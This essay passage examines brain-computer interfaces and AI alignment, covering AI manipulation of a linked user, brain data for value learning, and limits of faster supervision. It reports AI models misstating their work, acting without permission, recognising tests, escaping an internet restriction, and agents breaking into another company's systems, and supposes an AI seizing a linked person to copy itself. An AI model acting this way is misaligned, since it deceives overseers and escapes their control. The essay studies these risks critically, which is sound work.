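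Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all, and again found that users' attitudes moved towards the AI's position. Most participants did not notice the suggestions' bias or influence. The suggestions changed attitudes more than simply reading similar material did. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

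The participants took the surveys right after writing, so we can't tell much from these experiments about how long the change lasts. A mayor also knows more about her own city than most people know about the social effects of the internet, so her views might be harder to change. But the participants used the assistant for only a few minutes, could see every suggestion, and were free to type something else. Bradford Smith, a Neuralink patient, has used a chatbot in a similar way to draft his replies in ordinary conversation, and a linked mayor might use such an assistant all day for years.

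If the AI could also change her brain activity, the mayor might not see the suggestion at all. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fear that an AI which both reads and changes brain activity could steer a choice within milliseconds, before the person was aware of making one, and could gradually rewire the brain. They do not test this. Some headbands already on sale work in both directions in a limited way, monitoring the wearer's brain activity during sleep and playing sounds to alter it. Desmurget's patients also show that a current can create an urge to move, but a settled preference for streets over marshland is far more complex. If a device ever could produce such a preference, the mayor would presumably agree with it on reflection.

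Bhattacharjee and colleagues want the law to hold these systems to duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, as it does doctors and lawyers, and they want engineers to build those duties into the AI. This is a sensible proposal, but loyalty is harder to define when the adviser can change what the client wants. If a lawyer could make his client happy to lose, the client's satisfaction would not show that the lawyer had been loyal.

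### Influence and takeover

The obvious reply is that outside influence isn't enough to make a want somebody else's, because everyone's wants are shaped by it. Perhaps the mayor loves the marsh because a friend once took her birdwatching there. Teachers try to change what their pupils care about, and most people are grateful to the ones who succeeded.

The reply is right, so the objector needs a way to separate influence from takeover. Consent is a natural candidate. In Wait But Why, Naam imagines telling a brain interface to turn down his sugar cravings. The device would change what he wants, but at his request and for reasons he already had. The mayor might similarly ask to care less about what the newspapers say. Consent is less reassuring, though, when the AI has helped shape the person giving it. The mayor might agree to a small change, and the slightly different mayor who resulted might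 agree to another. After a few hundred changes, she could be content with a city she would once have tried hard to prevent.

A more useful question is what her new opinion depends on. The birdwatching trip worked because of the marsh. If her friend had taken her to look at a car park, she would have gone home bored. Suppose the AI has convinced her that the marsh is not worth saving. We can apply the causal test to her opinion in two ways. One is to change only the facts and ask whether she would have reached the same conclusion if the marsh had been full of rare birds. The other is to change only the AI's goal and ask whether she would now want to save the marsh if the AI had wanted to.

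If her opinion depends on the AI's goal and hardly at all on the marsh, her endorsement is no evidence that draining it was a good idea, even by her own standards. It seems fair to call that a takeover. Jakesch and colleagues ran a small version of this test by giving the same assistant different opinions about social media. Although the facts about social media stayed the same, the writers' views shifted toward the opinion the assistant had been given.

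Teachers would not pass this test perfectly either. If a school assigned pupils at random to a socialist or a libertarian economics teacher, the two groups' opinions would probably differ by the end of the year. The teacher's influence differs from the AI's partly in degree and partly because the pupil has other influences. She has other teachers, spends time away from school, and may have parents who dismiss the economics teacher's views. In time she may know more about the subject than he does. The mayor would be permanently connected to one adviser that knew far more than anyone else she could ask and supplied most of the facts she used to judge its advice.

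The AI could also tailor its influence far more precisely than a teacher, who might try two or three explanations on a class of thirty. With a good model of the mayor's brain, it could simulate thousands of ways of describing the marsh and use the one most likely to make her give it up. Adapting to a listener isn't wrong in itself, and good teachers do it constantly. But they can be satisfied when a pupil understands the argument and still disagrees, while an AI trying to secure the mayor's agreement would keep looking for a description that persuaded her.

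The mayor could protect herself somewhat by keeping a point of comparison outside the link. Before the operation, she could write down what she wanted for the city and why. She could spend a month with the link switched off before approving anything irreversible, and discuss the plan with people who had never had an implant. If her indifference to the marsh wore off during that month, that would suggest the link had caused it.

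Slower changes would be harder to catch, because a rewired brain stays rewired when the device is off. We could tell from her old notes that she had changed her mind about the marsh, but not whether the AI had manipulated her or she had simply learned about the mosquitoes. Someone without a link would have to count the mosquitoes to find out.

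## What the link would change about the alignment problem

The mayor would have less need to count mosquitoes if she knew her AI was aligned. This suggests a third position in the dispute, that who does the thinking in a linked system matters rather little. An aligned AI could do all of it and still build the city she wants, while a misaligned one could ruin the city even if it only chose the rainfall records.

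The researcher Carl Shulman argues in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023) that if the AI is trying to help the mayor, it will understand her very well when she speaks, so she doesn't need an implant to make it safe. If it isn't trying to help her, he argues, she would be unwise to let it read and alter her brain. niplav adds that faster interaction does little for safety unless people already have a way of interacting with an AI that makes it aligned.

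This counts against Musk's claim that people need implants to be safe from superintelligence, but not against implants for people such as Bradford Smith, who needs his to talk.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Musk now argues that a fast channel would make AI safer by telling it more exactly what people want. But an AI can receive its instructions accurately and still go beyond them. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch the following month. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, says OpenAI did so because the model, though better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools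 and services when this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, and this improvement may have had the same source as its failure to stay within its limits, since a model that has learned to push past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

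An implant would have delivered the user's request faster, and perhaps in more detail. That might have helped if the model overstepped because it misjudged what the user would allow, and Jain's remarks leave this possible. It seems less likely to have helped with the false reports, because a model doesn't need to know more about its user to tell her truthfully what it did.

OpenAI found these faults before release through ordinary testing, without linking anyone's brain to the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Some problems remain. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own safety document, the new model more often leaves out obstacles when it reports on its work and shows more signs of recognising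 when it is being tested. OpenAI says it is investigating the omissions. A model that recognises tests may behave well only during them, as the mayor's conditional AI might.

### Using the link before the AI has its goals

The dilemma assumes that the AI is already either aligned or misaligned when somebody connects it to a brain. This is true of the Grok test and of most versions of the mayor's story, but a developer could use brain signals while the AI was still in training, and those signals might affect what goals it ended up with. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be quite willing to help the mayor but have a poor idea of what would help.

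The philosopher Robert Long (2021), in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, distinguishes three ways the technology might matter. Enhancement would make people more intelligent, including alignment researchers. A merge would join humans and AIs, as Musk and Altman propose. Alignment aid would supply data from brains to improve the methods researchers use to align AI. Long finds it unclear what a merge would consist of, and reports that the idea is unpopular among AI safety researchers.

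Alignment aid largely avoids the dilemma. It works on an AI whose goals are still forming, and Long assumes it would only require reading from the brain, so the AI would get no write access. But it doesn't require a linked system. Volunteers in a laboratory could supply the data, and the mayor could later use the resulting AI through a screen. So even if alignment aid worked, it would give her no reason to have an operation, though it would be a good reason to fund brain recording.

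### What brain signals could add

Long thinks brain data could be useful because there would be more of it and it might be better. An AI trained on typed text has only the words. If it also had a recording of the writer's brain, it might learn something about how she arrived at them. A common worry is that an AI will learn to produce the same words as people by some inhuman method, then behave strangely when circumstances change. Training it to match people's thinking as well as their words might make this less likely.

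The most obvious use is value learning, which means inferring what people want from data about them, so that an AI can act on it. The difficulty is that behaviour usually has several explanations. Suppose the mayor rejects a tidal barrier, and the AI thinks it equally likely that the cost bothers her or that she is worried about the marsh. Her "no" fits both. But suppose a certain brain signal appears 80% of the time when the marsh is what bothers her, and 20% of the time when it is the cost. If the signal appears, the AI can raise the probability that she is worried about the marsh from 50% to 80%. A second, independent signal of the same quality would raise it to

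0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%.

Brain data could also make people's approval more informative. A person who rates an AI's answer usually gives one number, but a reader of Long's post suggested that an interface might pick up fifteen or so reactions at once, such as how funny, gross or exciting the person found it. Few people could report all those separately. The same reader warned that some of the relevant brain structures are deep and may be hard to reach.

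In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of what neuroscience might offer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) see the most promise where people can't easily put the relevant information into words. Their examples include moral judgements, intuitions about other people, and the split-second reactions that prevent car accidents. Brain recordings might also reveal when someone's behaviour doesn't match their thoughts or motives, as with flattery or malice.

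### Where brain signals could mislead

The calculation about the marsh works only if the AI is right about what the signal means. Suppose the signal actually marks surprise, and the mayor, who doesn't care about the marsh, is surprised each time she sees a new design for it. After one reading the AI is wrongly 80% sure that she loves the marsh, and after five it is 99.9% sure. More data makes an AI more confident, but makes it more accurate only if it interprets the data correctly. As with the plan to dredge the harbour, a confident AI has less reason to ask the mayor.

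Long uses the term "grounding" for the task of finding out which signals go with which feelings. The usual way to do this is to ask the person. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did so on a small scale in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*. Ten people wore EEG caps, which record brain activity through the scalp. Each person looked at 130 AI-generated pictures and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The researchers trained software to predict the answer from about two seconds of brain activity before the press, and it was right 81% of the time.

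They then let the software steer the image generators. Whenever it judged that the viewer was dissatisfied, an AI model rewrote the request and the generator tried again, up to a fixed number of times. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of pictures that satisfied the viewer rose from 65% on the first attempt to 92% after the retries. But the extra attempts would probably have helped even without readings from the cap.

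For a person who can't press a button, this could be very valuable. It adds less to value learning, because the software learned what satisfaction looks like from the button. If the two answers are equally common, pressing the button conveys one bit, while a guess that is right 81% of the time conveys only about

1 + 0.81 log₂ 0.81 + 0.19 log₂ 0.19 ≈ 0.3 bits.

The cap also detects only whether the viewer is satisfied, not what she would change. The viewers had three seconds to look at each picture, which is long enough to judge a picture but too short to judge a flood barrier.

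Some researchers hope to avoid asking people what they want by finding the brain's own measure of how good things are. Mineault and colleagues explain why this is hard. The brain has many kinds of reward, including food, sleep, affection and recognition, and their importance changes over a lifetime. Many of them also fade as a person gets enough. Water is highly rewarding to a thirsty person, but not after a few glasses. An AI that measured the mayor's rewards just before lunch might give food too much weight when planning the city.

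A good match with brain activity also doesn't show what the brain is trying to do. Mineault and colleagues describe a comparison between a language model that predicts the next word and one that translates German into English. Both predicted the brain activity of people listening to podcasts equally well, but the listeners spoke only English, so they could not have been translating from German.

Even with a perfect list of the brain's rewards, somebody would have to choose which ones to give an AI. Mineault and colleagues sensibly suggest including the desirable human motives and leaving out aggression and the pursuit of power. But the list wouldn't show which motives are desirable, and most of the disagreement about human values would reappear when people tried to choose.

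### What researchers have found so far

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose ideas Long drew on, asked how much meaningful data a person with a brain interface would produce in half an hour, compared with someone typing. The rates that Mineault and colleagues collected allow a rough answer.

| Source | Bits per second | Bits in half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, counting sounds | 39 | 70,000 |
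| Ordinary behaviour, such as typing | 10 | 18,000 |
| Implant that decodes speech | 13.3 | 24,000 |
| Brain scanner that decodes text | 7.0 | 12,500 |
| EEG cap used for spelling | 1.3 | 2,400 |

The interfaces in the survey did not yield much more meaningful data than a keyboard, and the cap yielded far less. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most of these figures measure how well a device recovers something definite, such as a word the person is trying to say. Hubinger also wanted to know about the rest of what a brain recording contains, but nobody can count that as meaningful data until someone has worked out what it means.

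Mineault and colleagues therefore think researchers should first find a use for which brain data is better than behavioural data, either because it costs less per bit or because it contains information that behaviour can't supply. Other researchers have had some success with speech. Their AI speech models got better at several language tasks after further training on brain scans of people listening to stories. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024) applied a similar method to morality, using brain scans of people who had rated how moral or immoral various actions were. Mineault and colleagues, apparently referring to this experiment, report that training language models on the scans had no clear effect, perhaps because there was too little data.

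*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses the brain's response to errors to speed up an AI's learning by trial and error, and *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training large AI models directly on brain data. Researchers could first try cheaper signals, such as facial expressions, heart rate and pupil size. In 2021 the safety researchers Long consulted knew of no alignment work that used even these. One reason was that research on language alone was cheaper and looked more promising.

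*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a meeting where sixteen researchers compared ways neurotechnology might help with alignment. They sorted their ideas into six groups, which included extracting human knowledge from brains, using brain signals as a reward for an AI in training, and copying whole brains into computers. They concluded that the ideas most likely to help with alignment were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop. They expected cyborgism, the group closest to a linked system, to be slow and difficult too, but without a correspondingly large benefit. The evidence is weak because the workshop lasted two hours and the participants ranked the ideas by judgement alone, but it came from people interested enough in the technology to attend.

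### Twice as fast, for a while

Enhancement and merging might still help if they made people better at supervising AI. niplav's main objection is that merging only speeds up interaction. A person at a keyboard can probably do everything that a person with an implant can, including correcting an AI, studying its choices and inspecting its inner workings. If an implant made someone twice as good a supervisor, they would lose the advantage as soon as the AI became twice as capable.

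This can be put as a formula. If the AI's capability doubles every *T* years, and supervision has to keep pace with it, then an implant that makes the supervisor *c* times better buys

*T* log₂ *c* years.

With *T* equal to one year, a twofold improvement gives people one year, a tenfold improvement about three, and a thousandfold improvement ten. Shulman is more pessimistic. He thinks the enhancements likely to be available would let people keep up with artificial general intelligence for a few weeks or months at most, because AI would by then be rapidly improving AI.

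Implants improve too, so the factor may not be constant. A comment on the workshop's report cites an estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years. If the benefit to the supervisor grew at that rate, a generous assumption, a twofold advantage over an AI that doubled every year would last about 14 months instead of 12.

Even a short-lived advantage can matter if it comes at the right moment. During a storm, the mayor's AI might revise the floodgate settings every ten minutes. If she needs fifteen minutes to check a revision, she has to let one in three through unchecked. With an implant that halved that time, she could check them all. When the next AI produced a revision every five minutes, she would again miss one in three, but by then the storm might have passed.

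OpenAI had a real emergency of this general kind on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training got around a restriction meant to keep it off the internet and used a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. Monitoring software flagged the incident after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. People who reacted twice as fast would have shortened that delay by more than an hour, but an automatic stop would have removed nearly all of it and wouldn't have required surgery.

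Shulman thinks that any benefit from enhancement would have to come from better decisions early on, such as ones that helped people align the first artificial general intelligence. If that AI helped to align its successors, it wouldn't matter much that humans later fell behind. This seems to be the best argument that a temporary advantage would be worth having, but the implants would have to arrive before the AI did, and even their advocates expect them to take at least ten years. Shulman adds that much of the difference in people's mental abilities arises while the brain is developing, so it may be hard to greatly improve an adult's brain.

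The advantage also depends on who gets the implants. niplav points out that they would help researchers who make AI more capable as well as those who try to make it safe. In the formula, *c* would rise, but *T* would fall. *T* would not fall if only safety researchers had the implants, but a company that wanted to sell them widely could hardly restrict them to that group.

Shulman mentions one use that would work on *T* from the other direction. If an interface could show whether someone was telling the truth, the leaders of the United States and China might use it to convince each other that they meant to keep a treaty on AI. A treaty that slowed AI development would give everyone more time, including the people who supervise AI. Today's decoders need a cooperative subject, so they are unlikely to catch a lying leader soon. Unlike Musk's use, this one would not require connecting a leader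 to an AI as a partner.

### Billions of linked people

Musk has another reason to think linked people would be safe, and it doesn't depend on any one of them keeping up with the AI. In a 2016 interview that Long quotes, Musk said that if anyone who wanted a link could have one, nobody would have to worry about an evil dictator AI, because "we are the AI collectively". If one human-AI pair tried to seize power, the others would presumably stop it.

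This argument is about how power is distributed, and it works only if each AI serves its own human. If the AIs had other goals, none of the billions of people linked to them would hold the power.

Whether the pairs could check one another also depends on whether their AIs would go wrong separately or together. Suppose each AI has a 1% chance of turning against its human. If the chances are independent and there are eight billion pairs, about 80 million AIs will turn, and the other 7.9 billion can try to contain them. If all the AIs are copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that none of them turns and a 1% chance that they all do, leaving no pairs to contain them. A handful of companies make today's most capable models, so the real situation would probably be closer to the second case.

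Large numbers of AIs do not necessarily restrain each other. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents that were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. These agents are an imperfect comparison for the billions of human-linked AIs Musk envisions, because they all belonged to one company and had no human partners with competing interests.

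Even if every AI were loyal, the balance would hold only if defence were about as easy as attack. If one city in a hundred releases a deadly virus, the other ninety-nine can't undo the damage by being careful. And if the balance did hold, it wouldn't require implants, because it depends on everyone having a loyal AI, which they could use through a phone.

Implants might concentrate power. A company that supplied the AI for a billion linked people could change all of them with one update, and so could a government that controlled the company. niplav cites an earlier analysis of whether brain interfaces could help stabilize a worldwide totalitarian state. A dictator who could influence what his subjects wanted would have much less to fear from their collective will.

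### What becomes harder with a link

Safety researchers often assume that people would at first confine a dangerous AI to computers, with no robots or factories under its control. A linked human would give it a way to act in the physical world. niplav suggests that an AI with write access to a person's brain might take control of her and use her to start copies of itself on other machines. A linked mayor, for example, can walk into a building, sign a contract and plug in a cable. Limiting the connection to a few bits and a small region of the brain might not be enough to protect her, because the brain's regions are interconnected. Those limits would also make the link much less useful.

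Even a device that could only read the mayor's brain would let the AI learn about human psychology faster than it could from conversation. A misaligned AI could then use that knowledge to manipulate people by ordinary means.

Attackers other than the AI she is linked to could also exploit the link. Neuralink's implant communicates by Bluetooth with an ordinary device, and AI has become good at finding weaknesses in such devices. Infobae reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. The model failed against fully protected targets, so good security still offers some protection. But if the link can write to her brain, a similar flaw could let an attacker write to it too.

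The link would also make it harder to stop trusting the AI. A person who begins to doubt a chatbot can close the window and think without it. If the mayor had relied on a link for years to remember names, follow arguments and judge plans, switching it off might leave her unable to do her job, and perhaps unable to judge whether her doubts were reasonable. She would have a strong motive to decide that they weren't. Her voters might also want her to keep the link on so that she could keep doing her job.

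A link would also make it harder for a company to withdraw a faulty model. OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fairly easily because no customer had it yet, and it released a replacement within two months. If millions of people had been thinking with the model when OpenAI discovered its faults, the company would have had to either leave an unreliable AI connected to their brains or take away something they had come to regard as part of their minds.
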